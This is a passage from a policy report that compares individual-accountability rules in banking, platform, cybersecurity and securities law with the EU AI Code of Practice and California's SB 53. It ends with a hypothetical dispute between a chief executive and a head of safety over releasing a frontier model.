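Members of a European bank's management body must have a good reputation, relevant knowledge and independence of mind, and a clean criminal record is not enough to show good repute. Under the 2024 directive, a large bank must send its supervisor an application at least 30 working days before a new executive member, or a new chair of the supervisory side, takes up the post. The supervisor can block the appointment of an unsuitable person and remove someone who becomes unsuitable later. The frontier AI rules contain no such check, so a founder with enough votes can run a frontier developer even if a regulator considers them unsuitable.

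Banks must also write a statement of duties for each executive member of the management body, each senior manager and each holder of a key function. A separate map shows the reporting lines between them. Supervisors can ask for these documents at any time. The AI Office learns from a company's safety framework how the company has allocated the Code's four responsibilities, but the Code does not require a statement for each person. The difference matters after a failure, when executives may disagree about who was responsible for preventing it.

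National authorities must be able to fine an individual up to €5 million. While a breach continues, they can also charge that person up to €50,000 a day for up to six months, or about €9 million in total. They can publish the person's name and temporarily ban them from working in a bank's management. When setting a penalty, they consider the person's degree of responsibility and income.

A bank itself can be fined up to 10% of its annual net turnover, or up to twice the profit it made from the breach. If a company with a turnover of 20 billion gained 1 billion by breaking a rule, the EU's AI Act would allow a fine of at most 600 million, leaving the company 400 million ahead. Either banking limit would allow a fine of up to 2 billion.

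### The compliance head at an online platform

The Digital Services Act of 2022 places extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It too uses the term "systemic risk", but for harms such as the spread of illegal content and damage to elections.

In the text published by the Council of the EU, Article 41 requires these companies to have a compliance function that is independent of their operations. The head of the function must be an independent senior manager who reports directly to the management body and may warn it about risks and breaches. The company cannot remove the head without the management body's prior approval, and it must give the head's name and contact details to the Commission and a national regulator. Several sentences in Article 41 come almost word for word from the banking directive.

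Lawmakers copied the bank rule for platforms but left out the requirement that the management body act "in its supervisory function" when it approves a dismissal. If executives hold most of the seats on a platform's management body, they could approve the dismissal themselves. The provider may also be a European subsidiary, like Meta's in Ireland, whose directors the parent company normally chooses. Both problems would arise if OpenAI's Irish board had to approve the dismissal of a safety officer.

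Article 41 also requires the management body to approve and review, at least once a year, the company's strategies for taking on and reducing systemic risks. The body must spend enough time on risk management, take an active part in decisions about it and make sure that it has adequate resources. The Code has a similar rule on resources, but it does not require the board to approve the safety framework or review it every year.

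Compliance officers must ensure that the platform identifies its risks and takes reasonable and effective measures against them, but they cannot stop the launch of a feature. If the company ignores a warning, the Commission can fine it up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, but the Act sets no penalty for a chief executive who ignores a warning or a compliance head who fails to give one.

The Code could have copied the rule on dismissal, as the Digital Services Act did three years earlier. It had less legal authority to do so, because the Code is voluntary and Article 41 of the Act is binding law.

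### Boards and cyber-resilience

Two other EU laws make the management body responsible for cybersecurity. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms since January 2025. It covers the risk that their computer systems fail or come under attack.

Under Article 5 (EUR-Lex text), the management body must define, approve and oversee the firm's arrangements for this risk, and it bears "the ultimate responsibility" for managing it. It must approve the firm's tolerance for the risk, the budget and the internal audit plans. It must also set up channels for reporting major incidents to it, and its members must train regularly so that they understand what they are approving.

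The rule on risk tolerance would make more difference at an AI company than the rest of DORA's Article 5. The Code lets a company leave approval of its risk criteria to the chief executive. Under a rule like DORA's, a chief executive who wanted to loosen a capability tier just before a launch would need the management body's approval. The launch itself would not need that approval, just as DORA does not require a bank's board to approve every software update.

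DORA requires member states to let their authorities penalise members of the management body and other individuals responsible for a breach. It sets no penalty amounts and makes the power "subject to the conditions provided for in national law", so a director's exposure depends partly on the country. A country may use criminal penalties instead. DORA also requires firms to keep the function that controls computer risk suitably independent, but it has no rule on dismissing the head of that function.

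The NIS2 Directive covers a much wider range of organisations, including power companies, hospitals and cloud computing providers. It already applies to Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which run large cloud businesses in Europe, but it concerns the security of their services, not whether a model is safe to release. Article 20, also on EUR-Lex, requires management bodies to approve their organisation's cybersecurity measures and oversee how staff carry them out. Members of these bodies must take training, and member states must make it possible to hold the bodies liable if the organisation breaks the directive's cybersecurity rules.

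"Liable" could mean several things. In Germany's version, managers who neglect these duties owe damages to their own company under ordinary company law. The company would have to claim the money, and it may be reluctant to sue the people who run it.

NIS2 lets authorities go further against organisations it calls "essential", the more critical of its two classes. If warnings and orders do not work, the authority sets a deadline for compliance. If the organisation misses it, the authority can ask a court or another competent body to bar the chief executive temporarily from managing the organisation. The ban ends when the organisation does what the authority required. Authorities can also appoint an officer to monitor the organisation's compliance for a fixed period.

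A similar ban might work well against the chief executive of an AI company who kept a model on sale after the Commission ordered its withdrawal. The ban would come too late for a model that outsiders had already downloaded.

NIS2 also requires that anyone with the authority to represent, control or take decisions for an essential organisation has the power to ensure that it complies, and that person may be liable for failing to do so. By contrast, the Code gives its monitoring officer responsibilities but no clear power to make anyone follow the officer's advice.

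### Britain's senior managers

The UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime was a response to scandals in which regulators fined banks but could rarely penalise the people in charge. A parliamentary commission reported in 2013 that top bankers had avoided blame by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. The regime has covered banks since March 2016 and most other financial firms since December 2019. It works in four steps.

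1. **Approval.** A firm may not give someone a designated senior post, such as chief executive, finance chief or head of risk, until a regulator has approved that person.
2. **A statement of responsibilities.** The firm sends the regulator a document that sets out which parts of the business the person will manage. Banks also keep a map of all their senior managers' responsibilities, which should leave no gaps.
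3. **A duty of responsibility.** If the firm breaks a regulatory rule, the regulator can pursue the senior manager in charge of that part of the business. It must prove that the manager did not take the steps one could reasonably expect of someone in that position to prevent or stop the breach.
4. **Personal sanctions.** The regulator can fine the manager without any upper limit, suspend or publicly censure them, or ban them from the industry.

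The original legislation would have made managers prove they had acted reasonably. Parliament dropped that requirement in 2016, which made the duty fairer to managers but harder to enforce. But the Financial Conduct Authority's rules forbid firms to pay a manager's fine or insure against it, so the manager bears the cost.

A separate criminal offence applies to senior managers of banks and a few other institutions who take or agree to a decision knowing that it might cause the institution to fail. The offence requires conduct far below what one could reasonably expect, and it applies only if the institution fails as a result. The maximum sentence is seven years in prison.

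At a frontier developer, a statement of responsibilities might put the head of safety in charge of testing and the chief executive in charge of release decisions. If the company released a model without a legally required test, a regulator could look up who was responsible and ask what that person had done to prevent it. A written objection from the head of safety would help their case and weaken that of a chief executive who had ignored it.

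But the duty of responsibility applies only when the firm itself breaks a rule. It would not apply if a company released a dangerous model without breaching its own vague framework under SB 53.

Most senior managers have no special protection from dismissal and cannot veto their colleagues' decisions. Heads of risk at UK banks are a partial exception, because the UK kept the EU rule on their removal after Brexit.

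In July 2025 the Treasury and the two financial regulators proposed to make the regime lighter. When a senior manager leaves unexpectedly, a firm can fill the post without approval for 12 weeks. Under the proposals, the firm would only have to apply for approval within that time, not obtain it. Firms could also report changes to statements of responsibilities periodically instead of each time one changes. The regulators planned to finish their first set of changes in 2026.

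The Treasury's proposals need legislation. They would reduce the number of posts that require advance approval and remove from statute the certification part of the regime, under which firms vouch each year for less senior staff. Regulators would replace that part with simpler rules. The duty of responsibility and the personal sanctions would remain.

### Signing for the accounts

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The Act applies to companies that file regular reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, mostly listed ones. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft are among them, and Anthropic has filed to list its shares.

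Section 302 of the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the chief executive and the finance chief each to certify every quarterly and annual report. They certify that they have read the report and that, to their knowledge, it contains no materially false or misleading statement and the accounts fairly present the company's position. They must also certify that they are responsible for the company's internal controls, have designed those controls so that important information reaches them, and have recently evaluated the controls. These duties make it much harder for an executive to stay ignorant and rely on the words "to their knowledge". Both officers must also tell the auditors and the board's audit committee about any significant weakness in financial controls and any fraud by managers.

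Section 906 adds a second certificate and criminal penalties. An officer who signs it knowing that the report does not meet the requirements faces up to a $1 million fine and 10 years in prison. If the officer acts wilfully, the maximums rise to $5 million and 20 years. Under section 304, the chief executive and finance chief may also have to return a year's bonuses and profits from selling shares if misconduct forces the company to correct its accounts.

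SB 1047, California's vetoed AI bill, would have required a yearly safety statement but set no separate penalty for an officer who signed it carelessly. The Sarbanes-Oxley certificates carry such a penalty but cover safety only indirectly. They apply to the annual report, which describes the main risks to the business, so the chief executive of a listed AI company could be penalized for certifying a report that misled investors about a dangerous model. Releasing the same model after describing the risk honestly would not breach Sarbanes-Oxley.

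The finance chief has some bargaining power because the company cannot file a proper report without both the finance chief's signature and the chief executive's. The chief executive can try to replace the finance chief with someone more willing to sign, but a listed company has to announce the departure within four business days, and investors would ask why.

The Act also requires a listed company's audit committee to consist only of independent directors. The committee hires, pays and oversees the outside auditor and must have a procedure for anonymous complaints about accounting. Illinois's AI law, by contrast, lets managers choose the safety auditor.

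### The order against Facebook

In July 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a settlement with Facebook, which it accused of breaking an earlier privacy order. Facebook paid $5 billion and accepted new governance rules. The FTC's *Proposed Decision and Order*, a later attempt to tighten those rules, dates the resulting order to 27 April 2020.

The order is particularly relevant to frontier AI because Mark Zuckerberg was Facebook's founder and chief executive and held most of its shareholder votes. It created a board privacy committee made up only of independent directors. An independent nominating committee chooses the members, and removing one requires a supermajority vote. The privacy committee must meet at least four times a year, review the privacy programme annually and meet with the outside assessor every quarter, according to Security Magazine.

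Facebook also had to appoint compliance officers to run the programme. The FTC stressed that these officers need the privacy committee's approval and can be removed only by that committee, "not by Facebook's CEO or Facebook ...". This protection is firmer than the one in EU banking law, where management can propose a dismissal and the supervisory side approves or refuses it.

Zuckerberg and the compliance officers must certify to the FTC every quarter that the company is following the programme, and every year that it is complying with the whole order. Facebook's *Final FTC Agreement Represents a New Level of Accountability for Privacy* (2020) presented these certificates as proof that the agreement had changed the company. Each person must certify independently, so the FTC could see if a compliance officer had refused to sign, even if Zuckerberg had signed. Anyone who signs a false certificate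 personally faces civil and criminal penalties.

Facebook must also review the privacy risks of each new or changed product before launching it and document its decisions. The order does not give the privacy committee or the compliance officers an express veto over a launch. In 2023 the FTC proposed something close to a veto, under which Facebook, by then called Meta, could not launch new products until the outside assessor confirmed in writing that the privacy programme had no material gaps.

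Like the terms California and Delaware obtained from OpenAI, these bind only one company. The FTC could seek similar terms from the AI companies it is now investigating if it found violations.

### How the AI rules compare

None of these regimes gives a risk or compliance officer a general veto, so the EU Code and SB 53 are not unusually weak in lacking one. They are weaker than the others mainly on protection from dismissal and consequences for individuals. The table applies the four questions that test whether a rule constrains a chief executive. For regimes that do not concern AI, "power to stop" means the power to block a comparable business decision.

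| Regime | Named person or post | Power to stop | Protection from dismissal | Personal consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU banking law | Heads of risk, compliance and audit; a statement of duties for each senior manager | No required veto inside the bank; supervisors can block unsuitable appointments | Yes, the supervisory side must approve removal | Fines of up to €5 million, daily penalties, temporary bans |
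| Digital Services Act, Article 41 | Head of compliance, whose name goes to the Commission | No veto | Yes, but the whole management body may approve removal | None in the Act |
| DORA | Management body | Management body approves risk policy, not each decision; authorities can order a firm to stop an unlawful practice | No | Penalties, on conditions set by national law |
| NIS2 | Management body, and people who represent or control the organisation | Management body approves security measures; authorities can order an organisation to stop a breach | No | Liability under national law; temporary ban on chief executives of essential organisations |
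| UK senior managers regime | Each approved senior manager | No veto over business decisions; regulators can refuse an appointment | Only for some posts, such as a bank's head of risk | Unlimited fines, bans; prison in rare cases of bank failure |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Chief executive and finance chief | Finance chief can refuse to certify a report, but cannot block the business decision | No approval rule, though whistleblower protections apply | Up to $5 million and 20 years in prison; loss of bonuses |
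| FTC order on Facebook | Chief executive and compliance officers | No express veto | Yes, only the independent privacy committee can remove compliance officers | Civil and criminal penalties for false certificates |
| EU Code of Practice | Posts or functions, which the company fills | No veto inside the company; the Commission can restrict or recall a model under the AI Act | No approval rule; a possible promise not to retaliate against people who disclose risks | None |
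| California's SB 53 | None | None | No approval rule; protection for some staff who report dangers | None for a release |

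## Do rules of personal accountability change what companies do?

Financial regulators have for years used rules that name, protect and punish individual managers. Most of the evidence on the effects of these rules comes from asking the managers themselves. It suggests that the rules make senior people take their responsibilities more seriously, but there is much weaker evidence on whether their companies then take smaller risks.

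### What British and Australian managers report

The most detailed review of the UK's senior managers regime is the *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) by the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises British banks and insurers. The PRA surveyed a sample of 140 of these firms, along with individual senior managers. Of the roughly 120 firms that answered, 96% thought the regime had changed behaviour in the industry for the better, as did 94% of the senior managers. About 70% of the PRA's supervisors found that the regime had helped them hold individuals to account.

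These figures are too favourable to take at face value. The PRA itself advised "a degree of caution" because the firms were answering their own regulator. Reid pointed out in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* that the sample covered less than a tenth of some 1,500 financial institutions. The questions also concerned behaviour in general, and a manager can behave more carefully without the bank making fewer bad loans. All British banks came under the regime at the same time in 2016, so there was no similar group outside it for comparison.

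A survey of bank employees gives a more believable number. The Banking Standards Board, an independent body, asked them whether senior leaders in their organisation took responsibility, especially when things went wrong. The share who agreed rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. The improvement is modest, and the regime may not explain all of it, because the mix of firms surveyed also changed.

Smaller studies found changes in the same direction as the PRA did. UK Finance, the industry's trade association, surveyed 60 senior managers at 25 banks and concluded that banks had become more cautious about risk, according to Mondaq's *Banks are now less likely to take risks*. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's other main financial regulator, interviewed bank staff and trade associations in 2019. It found that banks had made a "concerted effort" to apply the regime but had not finished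 work on the conduct rules, according to Pinsent Masons' *FCA to focus on SMCR conduct rules and cultural impact*.

Australia has a similar regime for bank executives. *Does executive accountability enhance risk management and risk culture?* combines a survey with 41 interviews at 15 organisations, and the researchers spoke to both accountable executives and their subordinates. They found that executives felt more accountable and that this made them more diligent about risk, as laboratory experiments had predicted. This is better evidence than a survey of executives alone, because subordinates can contradict a flattering account of their boss. But it is still evidence about effort, and the study did not compare losses at banks inside and outside the regime.

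### How often do regulators punish anyone?

British managers seem to be responding to a threat that regulators rarely carry out. Between 2017 and 2024, the FCA opened 68 investigations into senior managers and closed 35 of them, but only two people received a final notice imposing a penalty, according to City AM's *FCA under pressure to close cases into senior management*. The PRA investigated 26 individuals between January 2016 and late 2020, and the cases it had brought by then mostly concerned older rules.

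Firms don't report many offenders either. They must notify the regulators when they discipline someone for breaking the conduct rules, but in about four and a half years the PRA received 16 notifications about senior managers. The firms it supervises had some 7,850 senior posts, so this is about one notification a year for every 2,200 posts.

The best-known case is that of Jes Staley, the former chief executive of Barclays, who approved a letter to the FCA containing misleading statements about his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The FCA banned him from senior posts and fined him £1.8 million. A tribunal upheld the ban, and Brusnahan, in *Upper Tribunal upholds FCA ban on ex-Barclays CEO*, gives the fine as £1.1 million. The FCA also decided to fine the chief executive of BancTrust £99,600 for failing to disclose three matters, including an investigation by an American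 regulator (Mondaq, *FCA decides to fine Carlos Ricardo Fuenmayor £99,600 for disclosure failings*).

Both chief executives got into trouble over what they told the regulator. It is much easier to prove that a statement was misleading than that a risk was unreasonable. If AI regulators had similar powers, they would probably use them mainly against misleading statements too.

People in the industry disagree about what the low number of cases means. Hickman and Brener interviewed senior insiders for *Accountability in UK Financial Services* (2024). Some thought the lack of enforcement undermined the regime, while others thought a regime that prevents misconduct should produce few cases. The figures fit both views equally well. Enforcement has picked up recently. According to the law firm Ashurst, the FCA opened cases into 45 individuals between November 2024 and July 2025, including seven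 senior managers, three of whom were chief executives.

The power to refuse appointments may matter more than fines. By late 2020 the PRA had never formally rejected a candidate for a senior post, but in the preceding year firms submitted 1,360 applications and withdrew 98. Some firms presumably withdrew a candidate after learning that the regulator had doubts. This pressure works before the person takes the job and does not appear in the enforcement figures.

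### Did banks with strong risk officers do better in 2008?

The best evidence on outcomes concerns risk officers. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) studied 72 large US bank holding companies, which together held 78% of the banking system's assets. They used the companies' public filings to build an index of how strong and independent risk management was at each one. The index took account of whether one officer was in charge of risk across the whole company, how important that officer was and how well the board oversaw risk.

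Banks with higher scores on the index in 2005 and 2006 had lower "tail risk" during the crisis years of 2007 and 2008. Tail risk is the average loss on a bank's shares over the worst 5% of trading days in a year. The higher-scoring banks also had fewer bad loans, higher profits relative to their assets and better returns for shareholders.

Ellul and Yerramilli followed the same banks from 1995 to 2010 and found that a bank had lower tail risk in years that followed a higher risk-management score. Permanent differences between banks cannot explain this result, even if careful banks both hire strong risk officers and avoid bad loans. But a bank could have become more cautious for some other reason, then strengthened risk management and cut its risks at the same time. Further statistical tests suggested that this was not the whole explanation, but the two economists thought it was probably part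 of it and very hard to separate from the effect of the risk officers.

Ellul and Yerramilli also found that banks that had done badly in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk management over the next decade, and did not strengthen it more than other banks did. A company's culture therefore seems to affect both how much risk it takes and how much power it gives its risk officer. If a law forces a reckless company to appoint a risk officer, the company may not become more cautious. Ellul and Yerramilli considered whether risk managers have no real influence and banks employ them mainly to please the regulator. Their results are evidence against this for the average bank in their sample, but it could easily be true of a company that appoints an officer only because a law requires it.

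The study measures an officer's standing within the bank and doesn't test protection from dismissal, which European banking law provides and the AI rules lack. A separate study that Ellul and Yerramilli cite has a similar finding: mortgage lenders whose risk managers earned a larger share of top executives' pay had fewer defaults. An officer whom the chief executive cannot easily dismiss plausibly has higher standing too, but this is an inference.

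### Certificates and Facebook's committee

Sarbanes-Oxley certificates are harder to study, because Congress introduced them together with stricter rules on audits and internal controls. If accounts became more accurate afterwards, any of these changes might be the reason. Economists therefore studied a narrower measure. In June 2002, shortly before Congress passed the Act, the Securities and Exchange Commission ordered the heads of more than 900 large companies to swear to their accounts. Beverly Hirtle of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that shares in 42 bank holding companies rose when their chief executives did so. Utpal Bhattacharya and two colleagues found no clear reaction across a wider range of companies. At most, these studies show that investors sometimes found a signature reassuring, not that signing made any executive more honest.

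No one has done a comparable study of Facebook's privacy committee, and a study of one company would have no comparison group. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission said the outside assessor had found gaps and weaknesses in the company's privacy programme that posed substantial risks to the public. Meta rejected the commission's accusations. If the assessor was right, the committee, the protected compliance officers and the personal certificates were not enough to produce a sound programme within three years. However, the company had an outside assessor to find those gaps only because the same order required one.

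### Scapegoats, defensive records and reluctant candidates

Critics of personal accountability worry that the blame will fall on someone below the person who made the decision. The first British fine for breaking the senior managers' conduct rules gives this worry some support. In 2018 the bank TSB moved to a new computer system, and the failures that followed disrupted services for its roughly 5.2 million customers. The regulators fined the bank about £48.5 million, and the PRA later fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 (Linklaters' *PRA takes the UK's first enforcement action*). The chief executive does not appear to have been fined.

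The PRA had good reason to pursue Abarca, who held a designated senior post and was accountable for the bank's technology. But one executive rarely decides on a change of that scale alone. An AI company could similarly make one officer answer for another's decisions by naming its head of safety as the responsible officer while the chief executive kept the power to release models. A statement of responsibilities that assigned release decisions to the chief executive would make this harder.

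A second complaint is about paperwork. Some of the insiders who spoke to Hickman and Brener described a "cover your back" mentality, in which managers call in lawyers and avoid risk to protect themselves. Others thought that decisions had become more professional and better documented. Both groups may be describing the same change. The board can still learn that a model is dangerous from a memo that a head of safety wrote in self-defence. The greater risk is that people stop writing things down. If evaluators expect a prosecutor to read their notes, they may raise doubts by telephone instead, and the board will have less information than before.

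Excessive caution is also a smaller problem for frontier AI than for ordinary banking. If a nervous bank manager turns down a sound loan, a customer suffers and the public gains little. Delaying a model's benefits for a month because a safety officer is nervous may be worth it when the possible harm is an epidemic. Repeated delays for trivial reasons would be harder to defend.

Personal accountability might also deter good candidates. Most firms told the PRA that the regime had not stopped them from recruiting the people they needed, and Hickman and Brener were surprised to hear that it had made little difference. Their interviewees did not support reports that candidates demanded "danger money". However, these findings come from people who work in the industry, not from those who turned a job down. Some firms did find it harder to recruit from outside regulated finance, for example from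 information technology, although this was partly because such skills were in strong demand. A frontier developer would recruit mostly from that group.

Naming individuals could also weaken the board if directors decided that risk was now somebody else's job. Most British firms found that individual and collective responsibility complemented each other, though a few reported some tension.

### What the developers propose

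Two leading developers published policy proposals in 2026. Anthropic (2026) released its proposal in June, mainly for the US federal government. The proposal would require each large developer's safety framework to identify "the corporate officer primarily accountable" for carrying it out. The company would have to certify to a government agency every year that it had followed the framework, and would face civil penalties for a material misrepresentation. Penalties for offences such as skipping a required evaluation would increase with repeated violations and with the company's worldwide revenue.

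Anthropic's proposal would add a named officer and a yearly certificate, neither of which California's SB 53 requires. It is still much weaker than Sarbanes-Oxley, because the company would certify without any executive having to sign personally, and Anthropic proposes no penalty for individuals. The officer would be accountable for implementing the framework but might have no say over releases. Anthropic already has a similar post, the Responsible Scaling Officer, so it would have to change little to comply.

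In its more forceful proposals, Anthropic argues that there should ultimately be a way to "block or deter" the release of dangerous models, and it offers lawmakers several options. An agency could act if a developer skipped a required evaluation, if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little time, or if the evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrected the problem or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. To guard against overreach, lawmakers could require the agency to go to court first.

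Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, sets out the company's position in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026). He calls for mandatory federal safety rules and complains that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules". He endorses two California bills, one to create a process for designating independent organisations to assess AI risks and the other to set registration and independence requirements for AI auditors. He also supports the audits in a Massachusetts bill. He does not propose a named officer, a signed certificate or personal liability.

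Both companies would therefore accept much more outside scrutiny, but neither asks lawmakers to penalise its executives. The Senate's draft bill would likewise place a duty of care on companies. This choice obviously suits the developers, but there is also a reasonable argument for it. Outside evaluators can discover that a model is dangerous, whereas the threat of a fine for the chief executive only gives someone a reason to check whether it is.

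### Internal audit and its trade-offs

Gomez and colleagues offer the most detailed plan for reform inside the company. They propose an internal audit function that reports to the board and could work at three levels.

| Level | What auditors would check | Cost and delay | How quickly findings go out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Whether tests for dangerous abilities reflect what the model can really do, and whether its safeguards hold | High | Quickly |
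| Systems | Whether security, monitoring and incident response work in practice | Medium | More slowly |
| Governance | Who may approve a release, whether warnings reach the board, and whether managers follow the safety framework | Low | Slowest |

Governance audits are the cheapest kind and the most relevant to a chief executive's power, but they can miss technical problems. The credit agency Equifax had written policies on risk and security before its 2017 data breach, but had not fixed a known software flaw. Gomez and colleagues therefore recommend combining governance audits with audits at other levels.

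The company would have to decide who does the auditing. Its own employees know its systems and can see secret material safely, but outsiders may doubt their impartiality. An outside firm looks more independent, unless it also sells the company consulting services, but it would need access to information that a thief or hostile government would want. Gomez and colleagues prefer to have a chief audit executive inside the company bring in outside specialists. The arrangement can change as the company grows. The British bank Monzo outsourced all its internal audit in 2018 and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

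Auditors can learn who is supposed to approve a release from organisation charts and written policies, but they need interviews, incident records and internal messages to learn who actually does. For the most sensitive technical material, a company could give auditors brief, monitored access, as OpenAI did when it let the research organisation Apollo Research inspect the reasoning of some of its models.

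Gomez and colleagues regard a yearly audit as the baseline, with quicker reviews after an unexpected event, such as a release without the required safety approval. A quick review takes six to eight weeks, which is between a third and a half of the roughly 110 days they cite between major releases. The auditors could finish before the next release but would usually be too late for the one that prompted the review.

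This study is about design and does not test whether auditing makes AI companies safer. The auditors would also have no power to stop a release.

### Protection, signatures and licences for AI executives

Lawmakers could go further by adapting the stricter rules from finance. The simplest would copy European banking law and require independent directors to approve the dismissal of a developer's chief risk officer. This would cost a company very little and make it safer for the officer to write an honest assessment. A founder who controls the board could get around the rule, but lawmakers could follow the Facebook order and give the decision to a committee whose members the founder cannot easily remove. Critics could object that an officer with secure tenure might obstruct releases without good reason. That objection would be stronger if the officer had a veto, because an officer who only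 gives advice cannot stop a release.

Accountants have detailed standards for deciding whether a company's accounts are fair, but no equivalent standard exists for deciding whether a model is safe. A chief executive who certified that a model was safe would therefore be signing an opinion, which a prosecutor could hardly ever prove dishonest.

It would be more useful for the chief executive to certify three facts: that the company ran every test its framework requires, that the directors received the results, and that the certificate lists every written objection from the safety team. A regulator could check each of these. The British cases suggest that regulators have the most success when a manager has told them something false. A certificate due before each release would also make the chief executive ask questions while there was still time to act on the answers, which an annual certificate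 might not.

Even a well-drafted certificate could become a formality. Before signing the official certificate, a chief executive might require each subordinate to sign a similar statement, and so push the responsibility back down to them. The law could limit this by making the chief executive vouch for how the company had verified the facts, as California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required of a senior officer.

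A full senior managers regime for AI would add government approval of appointments, written responsibilities and personal penalties. Britain is making its own senior managers regime lighter. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2025) reported that firms broadly supported the regime but complained about its cost, and stated an aim to halve the burden. The FCA and the PRA confirmed a first set of changes in April 2026. A bill now before Parliament would let firms notify the regulators of some senior appointments instead of seeking approval, according to Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026).

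This retreat is a weaker argument against an AI version than it may seem, because much of the cost comes from the existing regime's breadth. In June 2025 about 139,000 people below senior manager level held certificates that their employers must renew every year, and in 2024–25 the two regulators approved more than 6,000 applications for senior posts. An AI regime could cover only five or six people at each developer.

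### How far do the lessons from banking carry over?

Vetting individuals would be easier because there are few frontier developers. If a law covered 15 companies and five posts at each, a regulator would have 75 people to assess and could interview all of them, whereas the PRA interviews about 5% of its candidates. But the regulator would need staff who understand frontier models, and it would have to compete for them with the developers it regulates, which pay extremely well. Hickman and Brener heard complaints that even the FCA, in a long-established field, lacked staff and expertise. With so few companies, there would also be few cases, so executives would wait years to learn what the law expected of them.

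Measuring risk is a more serious difficulty. Ellul and Yerramilli could calculate a bank's tail risk from its daily share price and count its bad loans. Nobody can measure the chance that a model will help cause an epidemic nearly as precisely. The British duty to take reasonable steps relies on a shared idea of what a competent manager would do, and in AI safety that idea is still forming. A regulator who tried to enforce the duty now might let nearly everyone off, or punish whoever happened to be in charge when something went wrong. Most of this problem would be avoided by duties that a person has clearly either met or not, such as running a promised test or passing a warning to the board.

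Finally, regulators, managers and researchers can learn from bank failures because they happen fairly often, but the worst AI harms might happen only once. The PRA fined Abarca in 2023, about five years after TSB's computer failure, and in five years a frontier developer might release 16 major models. A penalty that late can still deter an executive who expects to be around to pay it, but it does nothing for the victims, and the industry may learn from it only after the damage is beyond repair. Rules that take effect before a release, such as approval of senior appointments, protection for the risk officer and a certificate due in advance, depend much less on learning from a first disaster.

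## Would these rules stop a chief executive from releasing a risky model?

Frontier developers do not yet face bank-style rules that apply before a release. If a chief executive and a head of safety disagreed about a launch today, the main rules that applied would be the EU Code and California's SB 53.

### A disputed launch

A Delaware company that has signed the Code and is large enough for SB 53 to apply plans to release a new model on Monday 8 February 2027. Under the company's safety framework, a model reaches the third tier of biological risk if it can significantly help people with no scientific training make a dangerous pathogen. A model in that tier needs a filter that blocks dangerous questions and withstands determined attempts to get around it.

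On 1 February the head of safety reports that the model has reached the third tier. In a test with 40 volunteers, those who used the model planned a laboratory procedure far better than those who did not. The filter stops ordinary questions, but skilled testers get past it about once in 20 attempts. She advises delaying the release by six weeks, until 22 March. The chief executive thinks the test exaggerates the danger, because 40 people is a small sample and planning a procedure is easier than carrying it out. He concludes that the model is still in the second tier and orders the release.

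He could be sincere, and even right. Anthropic has been similarly unsure about real models. Holden Karnofsky writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company switched on stronger protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large effort that included a randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky calls this the "grey zone". The outcome of a dispute in that zone will often depend on who has to prove what.

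Whoever approves the release, the company must meet these deadlines:

| Deadline | What the company must share | With whom | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 February | A transparency report summarising its risk assessments and their results | The public | SB 53 |
| 8 February | A Model Report, or an interim version of it | AI Office | EU Code |
| 1 March | The full Model Report, if it sent an interim one | AI Office | EU Code |
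| 31 March | Concerns that staff have raised through the internal channel this quarter | Officers and directors | SB 53 |

None of these deadlines falls before launch day. According to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Code, the interim report must contain the company's reasons for going ahead and any major changes in the overall risk landscape, but the company can leave the test results for the full report. If the AI Office accepted that the company was acting in good faith, it might receive the test results three weeks after the chief executive's argument for release.

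### If the chief executive has the final say

Suppose first that the framework lets the chief executive decide which tier a model is in and whether to release it.

Under the EU Code, the chief executive must find the risks acceptable by the company's own criteria, with a safety margin in case tests understate what the model can do. He is arguing that the test overstated the model's abilities, so the margin counts against him if the result is close to the limit. The Code's recitals also mention the precautionary principle for risks that cannot be fully assessed from the available data. He would need evidence for his claim, such as a better test with a different result.

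He could instead accept that the model is in the third tier and argue that the filter is good enough. This argument is weaker, because the Code requires a framework to describe the safeguards the company would need in each tier, and this framework describes a filter that withstands determined attacks. If the framework had required only "appropriate safeguards against misuse", he could have argued more easily that the filter was enough.

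SB 53 constrains the chief executive even less. It does not prohibit dangerous releases, so he violates it only if he violates the framework, and the framework lets him decide the tier. California would have to prove that he had not really applied the framework.

The closest real case is the Midas Project's complaint about OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's defence relied on a judgement that the model could not work independently for long periods. OpenAI based that judgement on indirect tests and the opinions of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, and acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure the ability. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

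OpenAI could at least point to its safety group's support. In the invented case, the head of safety has objected in writing, which makes it harder to call the chief executive's reading reasonable. The chief executive would still have a decent defence in California, but a rather poor one in the EU unless he had better evidence.

On launch day the public would see a summary of the assessments and their results. The summary would probably be misleading if it omitted the volunteer test, but it might not be if it omitted the head of safety's advice, because SB 53 requires developers to summarize results rather than opinions. The AI Office would eventually see more, including all the relevant test results, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and any available reports by outside evaluators. Its specialists could then judge the chief executive's interpretation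 of the evidence, but only after the model was on sale.

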